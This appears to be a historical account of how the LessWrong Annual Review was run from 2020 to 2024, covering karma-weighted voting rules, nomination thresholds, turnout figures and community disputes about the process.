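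The table in the results post ranked the posts by the high-karma tally alone, with a link to the rest of the data. The same commenter thought the team had ignored the other voters, and wrote that it would be fair to let only high-karma users vote, but not to invite everyone and then disregard most of them. A team member replied that the table was labelled with the votes it showed, and that the team would look at both tallies when it awarded prizes. The choice of tally made little difference to the top ten. Apart from first place, it affected only which of two posts came tenth and which eleventh.

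The commenter suggested settling on a fixed weight, and tried counting high-karma votes twice as much as the others. If A is a post's total from all voters and H its total from high-karma voters, then A − H is its total from everyone else. Giving those other votes half weight makes the combined score

H + (A − H)/2 = (A + H)/2,

which is the plain average of the two tallies. The commenter had picked the weight for no special reason and was amused to find that it came out so neatly. The team member had been thinking of counting high-karma votes three times as much, which gives (A + 2H)/3.

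| How much a high-karma vote counts | Combined score | First place |
|---|---|---|
| The same as any other | A | *microCOVID.org* |
| Twice as much | (A + H)/2 | *microCOVID.org* |
| Three times as much | (A + 2H)/3 | *microCOVID.org* |
| Only high-karma votes count | H | *Draft report on AI timelines* |

The threefold weight is close to that of the 2019 Review, whose rough 70:30 split works out to a weight of about 3.3. *microCOVID.org* still had a very large lead under the threefold weight. The post at the top of the published table would therefore have come first only if the team gave other voters much less weight than it had said it would, or none. The team member leaned toward using a weighted average in future results posts. For the 2020 Review, they suggested giving extra prize money to both winners.

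The team had $10,000 to award based on the vote, up from $2,000 two years earlier, and promised to match up to $5,000 in user donations for a second set of prizes. It had no fixed rule for how many posts counted as winners. In earlier years it had gone down the ranking until the book was full, skipping posts that did not suit print. A colleague of the team member suggested looking for "cliffs", sharp drops in score from one post to the next. The high-karma tally had a group of four posts at the top, then another four, then a less distinct group of six. One reader had graded students in much the same way, so that nobody would miss an A by a quarter of a percent.

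## The 2021 Review onwards: adjusting the same system

The LessWrong team has not changed the Review dramatically since the 2020 Review, though its summary of how the Review works tells users that the process is not "locked in stone" and might change dramatically. The Reviews of 2021 to 2024 all had a preliminary vote, a discussion phase and a final vote, with the same 1-4-9 buttons and 500 points. A post still needed at least one review to reach the final vote. The biggest change was to how much a voter's karma counted.

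| Review | Accounts that could vote | Posts published | Posts nominated | Posts reviewed | Voters | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Registered before 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 149 | 238 | Threefold from 1,000 karma |
| 2022 | Registered before 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 333 | Threefold from 1,000 karma |
| 2023 | Registered before 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 408 | Rises gradually with karma |
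| 2024 | Registered before 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 | Rises gradually with karma |

For 2023 and 2024, the team's count of reviewed posts includes only those with a positive total in the vote.

### The 2021 Review: a second vote to nominate

The 2021 Review opened on December 1, 2022, with two weeks of preliminary voting and then about a month for reviews. In the 2020 Review, a post needed one positive vote to reach reviewers. The 2021 Review required two, because the team thought at least two people should consider a post good before reviewers gave it priority. The team also added a way to sort for posts that were one vote short. One user asked in the comments for someone to give a second vote to a post they had voted for.

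*Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports 452 nominated posts. A year later, RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase*, put the number for the same review at 291. The larger count probably includes every post with a preliminary vote, and the smaller only those with two positive votes. If so, the new threshold removed about a third of the posts, and the review requirement then removed about half of the rest.

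One user wanted to give a post −1 but also wanted the Review to examine it, since it had been prominent. A team member suggested voting +1 for now and changing the vote later, and added that it was fine for the Review to skip the post if nobody still thought it important after two years. The user suggested a separate "Mistakes Review" for things the community had got wrong.

The team also let users nominate writing from other sites, as long as someone posted a link to it on LessWrong. The team wanted to know if the best LessWrong post was only the tenth-best thing the site's readers had read that year. It admitted that the decision was last-minute and possibly a terrible idea. A series published on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, came 40th. It was about Georgism, the economic doctrine that favors taxing land.

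By the end of the nomination phase, 139 people had cast 1,815 votes and written 72 reviews, according to *The 2021 Review Phase*. To get more reviews, the team built a simpler page that listed the ten leading posts without a review, ranked by the votes of users with 1,000 or more karma, and asked each user to review three. High-karma users therefore had extra influence over which posts got a review, and so over the ballot.

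The team updated the preliminary totals only once, for the last week of reviewing, so that people could concentrate on posts likely to win. It thought continuous updates would make people vote too strategically. As in the 2019 Review, a late review could still add a post to the ballot during the final vote. The team had not intended this, but decided to treat the end of the review phase as a "soft deadline".

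As in the 2020 Review, the team said it would publish one set of results for high-karma users and another for everyone, but the results post has a single ranking and doesn't include the vote weights. Raemon later wrote that votes from users with 1,000 karma had counted three times as much as other users' votes in "the past few years". The 2021 and 2022 rankings were therefore probably weighted totals, using the weight a team member had favored after the 2020 Review.

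### The 2022 Review: whether negative votes count

*The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) scheduled two weeks for nominations starting December 4, then four weeks for discussion and two weeks for the final vote. It also said the two preliminary votes a post needed could be "positive or negative". But when a user asked how to deal with a misleading post, one team member replied that two positive votes were necessary, and the team began arguing about the rule in the comments.

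habryka's view, which a colleague passed on, was that a negative vote is strong evidence that a post deserves a review, since somebody has gone out of their way to say that it is actively bad. The colleague expected users to mark down only 10 or 20 of the roughly 4,500 posts from 2022, and thought each of these was at least 30 times as likely as an average post to be worth reviewing. The other team member objected that lots of posts are bad and reviewers cannot cover them all. They also worried about overwhelming the reviewers, having run a query that seemed to show 128 extra posts. But that query had counted posts with a single positive vote. The proposal was to admit posts with any two votes other than zero, and its supporter would have been surprised if this added more than four.

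RobertM counted 339 nominated posts a few days after the nomination phase ended. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* says that 363 posts "with 2+ votes" were open to review. Negative votes could account for some of the 24 extra posts, and late votes for others. The instructions for the next two Reviews specified two positive votes.

The team printed no book for the 2021 or 2022 Review. Each earlier set of books had taken four or five months of staff time and lost money once the team counted that time. Instead, the team put the top 50 posts of each year on a new page of the site, sorted into categories, so voters had a fixed cutoff.

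The 2022 results also break down turnout by karma.

| Karma of voter | Voters | Votes cast | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 26 | 63 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 999 | 186 | 2,143 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 or more | 121 | 2,801 | 23.1 |

High-karma users were 36% of the voters but cast 56% of the votes. Counting each of their votes three times raises their share to 79%, ignoring differences in how strongly people voted. The same people had cast 69% of the ballots in the 2019 Review. Opening the vote to everyone had therefore brought in many new voters without giving them much control over the result.

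One user had a different worry, that posts about AI, which had become LessWrong's main subject, would take all the top places and discourage people from writing about anything else. The top seven posts in the final ranking were all about AI. In the comments on *Vote in the LessWrong review! (LW 2022 Review voting phase)*, the user added that a single ranking gives people who read only one kind of post an incentive to vote +1 on every post of that kind and −1 on every other post. On the 168-post ballot, this would use only 168 points and put a gap of 2 between each post of that kind and each of the others. Separate rankings would remove the benefit of voting down other kinds of post.

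A team member thought the site would probably present AI and non-AI posts separately, and that the team might go as far down as 75th place to find posts on other subjects, but did not want to depart much from the vote. This affected only how the site displayed the winners, since everyone still voted on one list. Raemon had considered removing the −1 button after the 2020 Review, but it remained. A commenter on the 2022 results thought that people giving −1 to many posts might explain why nearly every post had a few negative votes.

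The team apologized and extended the final vote by 24 hours after a voter who had used only about 300 points came back on January 31, the advertised last day, and found that voting had closed early that morning. A year earlier, someone had set aside the last day for nominations and was caught out by a similar misunderstanding about whether the closing date was inclusive.

### The 2023 Review: civic duty and a new weight for karma

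*The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024) kept the two-week, four-week and two-week phases but stated more plainly what the team expected of users. In the nomination phase, the team asked them to spend about 30 minutes voting and to write two short reviews explaining why a post had been valuable. It then asked for three more reviews in the discussion phase that gave voters new information, and for final votes on at least six posts. Raemon called this a "civic duty" but conceded that the team could ask this of users only to the extent that they trusted the team.

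The request followed from Raemon's view of what the Review was for. Raemon saw choosing the best posts and rewarding lasting work as about half of its purpose, but cared more about a side effect, that many members would spend two months thinking together about how the site's ideas fitted into a larger picture. Every November, Raemon wondered whether this justified the effort, since the team could instead spend a week on the first vote and stop there. That would still produce a list of winners, but it would give people little reason to reread or argue about anything.

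Raemon thought the biggest weakness of past Reviews was that people had little incentive to write careful reviews, because readers soon lost sight of them. The team had used prizes to make up for this. Now any review with 10 or more karma would appear beside the winning post on the site's "Best of LessWrong" page and in the features at the top of the homepage. The nomination page also began listing posts that a user had read or commented on, which helped people who rarely upvoted anything.

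Raemon also asked whether the ballot should hide authors' names. The team had hidden them in the first Review, but had since come to care more about helping people get through the list than about presenting it perfectly neutrally. Raemon doubted that hiding names achieved much, because voters see who wrote a post as soon as they open it. The first Review supports this, since the author's reputation still counted against *Affordance Widths*.

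The change to voting power dealt with a jump in the old rule, which tripled a user's weight at 1,000 karma and never raised it again. Raemon thought this gave too much power to people who had just passed 1,000 and too little to those who had shown good judgment for much longer. But karma was a messy measure, so Raemon did not want to give the highest scorers too much power either. The first plan was to give users a weight of 1 at 500 karma, 2 at 1,000, and 1 more for each further doubling.

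By the time of *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the team had settled on an existing measure, the strength of a user's strong upvote, as the voter's weight. A vote of strength n from a voter of weight w now added w × n to a post's total. The table compares the three rules, using the strong-upvote scale that jimrandomh and others described and extending Raemon's planned scale beyond 4,000 karma, where the examples stopped.

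| Karma | Old weight | Raemon's first plan | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 3 | About 11 | 16 |

The first plan would have given no influence to people without karma, such as the 26 who voted in the 2022 Review. The final rule let them vote, but a user with 1,000 karma now had six times their influence instead of three. Differences among established users were smaller than in the plan. Most long-term users had a weight of 8 or 9, and a few had 14. A vote of 9 from a user with a weight of 14 added 126 to a post's total, compared with 9 from a newcomer.

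This was the first Review in which vote weight rose with karma throughout the scale. High-karma users had all had equal weight since 2018. To keep people from working out who had cast which vote, the team showed individual votes at their original strength, before multiplying them.

Of the 408 people who voted, 161 (39%) cast the six votes that the team had asked for as a minimal civic duty. One hundred people wrote reviews.

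### The 2024 Review: the same rules and more doubts

The 2024 Review began in December 2025. The team member who announced it, one of its more skeptical organizers, joked that the team argued every year about whether to hold a Review and always decided it was worth the time. He or she also argued that few questions on LessWrong can be settled by a decisive experiment, so the site needs some other way to check whether the posts that excited people still make sense once the novelty has gone.

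The team kept the previous year's procedure and requests. In its instructions, it still promised separate results for high-karma users and for everyone, but the ranking it published again used the strong-upvote weights.

In January 2026 the team extended the discussion phase because it thought the leading posts had not received enough thorough criticism. It especially wanted critical reviews of the likely top ten, and ideally serious assessments of all 50 posts that would be featured. To show reviewers which posts needed defending or attacking, it published the top 50 as they had stood on January 1, about two weeks earlier. As in the 2021 Review, the team did not update the totals continuously, to discourage voters from strategically moving their points elsewhere as they watched a post's lead grow.

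The team also pointed people to a leaderboard of reviewers, which it had first built in a hurry during the 2021 Review. Reviewers could use it to see which of their reviews were worth polishing. The team advised them to put the main point in the first sentence, because the site would show that part beside a winning post. Members differed on whether reviews should explain what was great about a post or what it lacked. The team hoped authors would correct notable errors, but people often disagreed about what counted as one. Later readers would at least see the disagreement in the displayed reviews.

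In the end, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, 11% fewer than the year before. Of the voters, 135 (37%) cast the six or more votes needed to keep a ballot icon on the homepage, where everyone could see it for the last few days of voting. In the 2023 Review the share was 39%, so the icon did not noticeably increase the proportion of voters who cast as many votes as the team asked.

One user complained that 500 points was too many because most people could not use them all by voting naturally, which would give the most active readers more power. The user expected to turn some 1s into 4s and some 4s into 9s to use up the budget, and doubted that an average voter would bother. The arithmetic supports the complaint, since someone who casts six votes can use at most 270 points, even if every vote is a 9. With a budget of 250, that ballot would shrink only slightly, but a ballot of fifty 4s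 would lose about a third of its strength. The karma weights add to active readers' advantage, because people who have read the most posts also tend to have the most karma. However, a smaller budget would reduce the influence of people who had honestly judged many posts, and Raemon had earlier been content for others to vote on just the few they knew. The team did not answer the complaint in that discussion.

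Another user asked why the final ballot included a post that nobody had reviewed during the discussion phase. Nobody answered this question there either, but the soft deadline is a likely explanation. The team had knowingly kept a practice of letting a post join the ballot late if somebody reviewed it after the final vote opened.

The review requirement also gave critics a reason to stay silent, even though the team was asking for critical reviews. A user pointed out that a post's first review puts it on the ballot even if the review is hostile, so someone who thinks the post undeserving does best to wait until an admirer has reviewed it. The user proposed that reviews marked as critical, or written by someone who had voted against the post, should not count toward the requirement. Someone replied that any review also brings a post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see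 it and vote for it, but was not sure that this needed solving. Critics who do review a post first risk only so much, since voters can still give it a negative total.

Somebody also revived the idea of a review for bad posts. They argued that the existing process selects posts that have lasted but does little to identify popular ones that were false or badly confused. They also thought the social side of an "anti-review" might be even worse. One person answered that readers could compare a post's karma with its result in the Review. That comparison would also pick out posts that people had merely forgotten. Another recommended writing a critical review that earned at least 10 karma. A post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their overseers, won the 2023 Review. The site now shows John Wentworth's case against such research beside the post.
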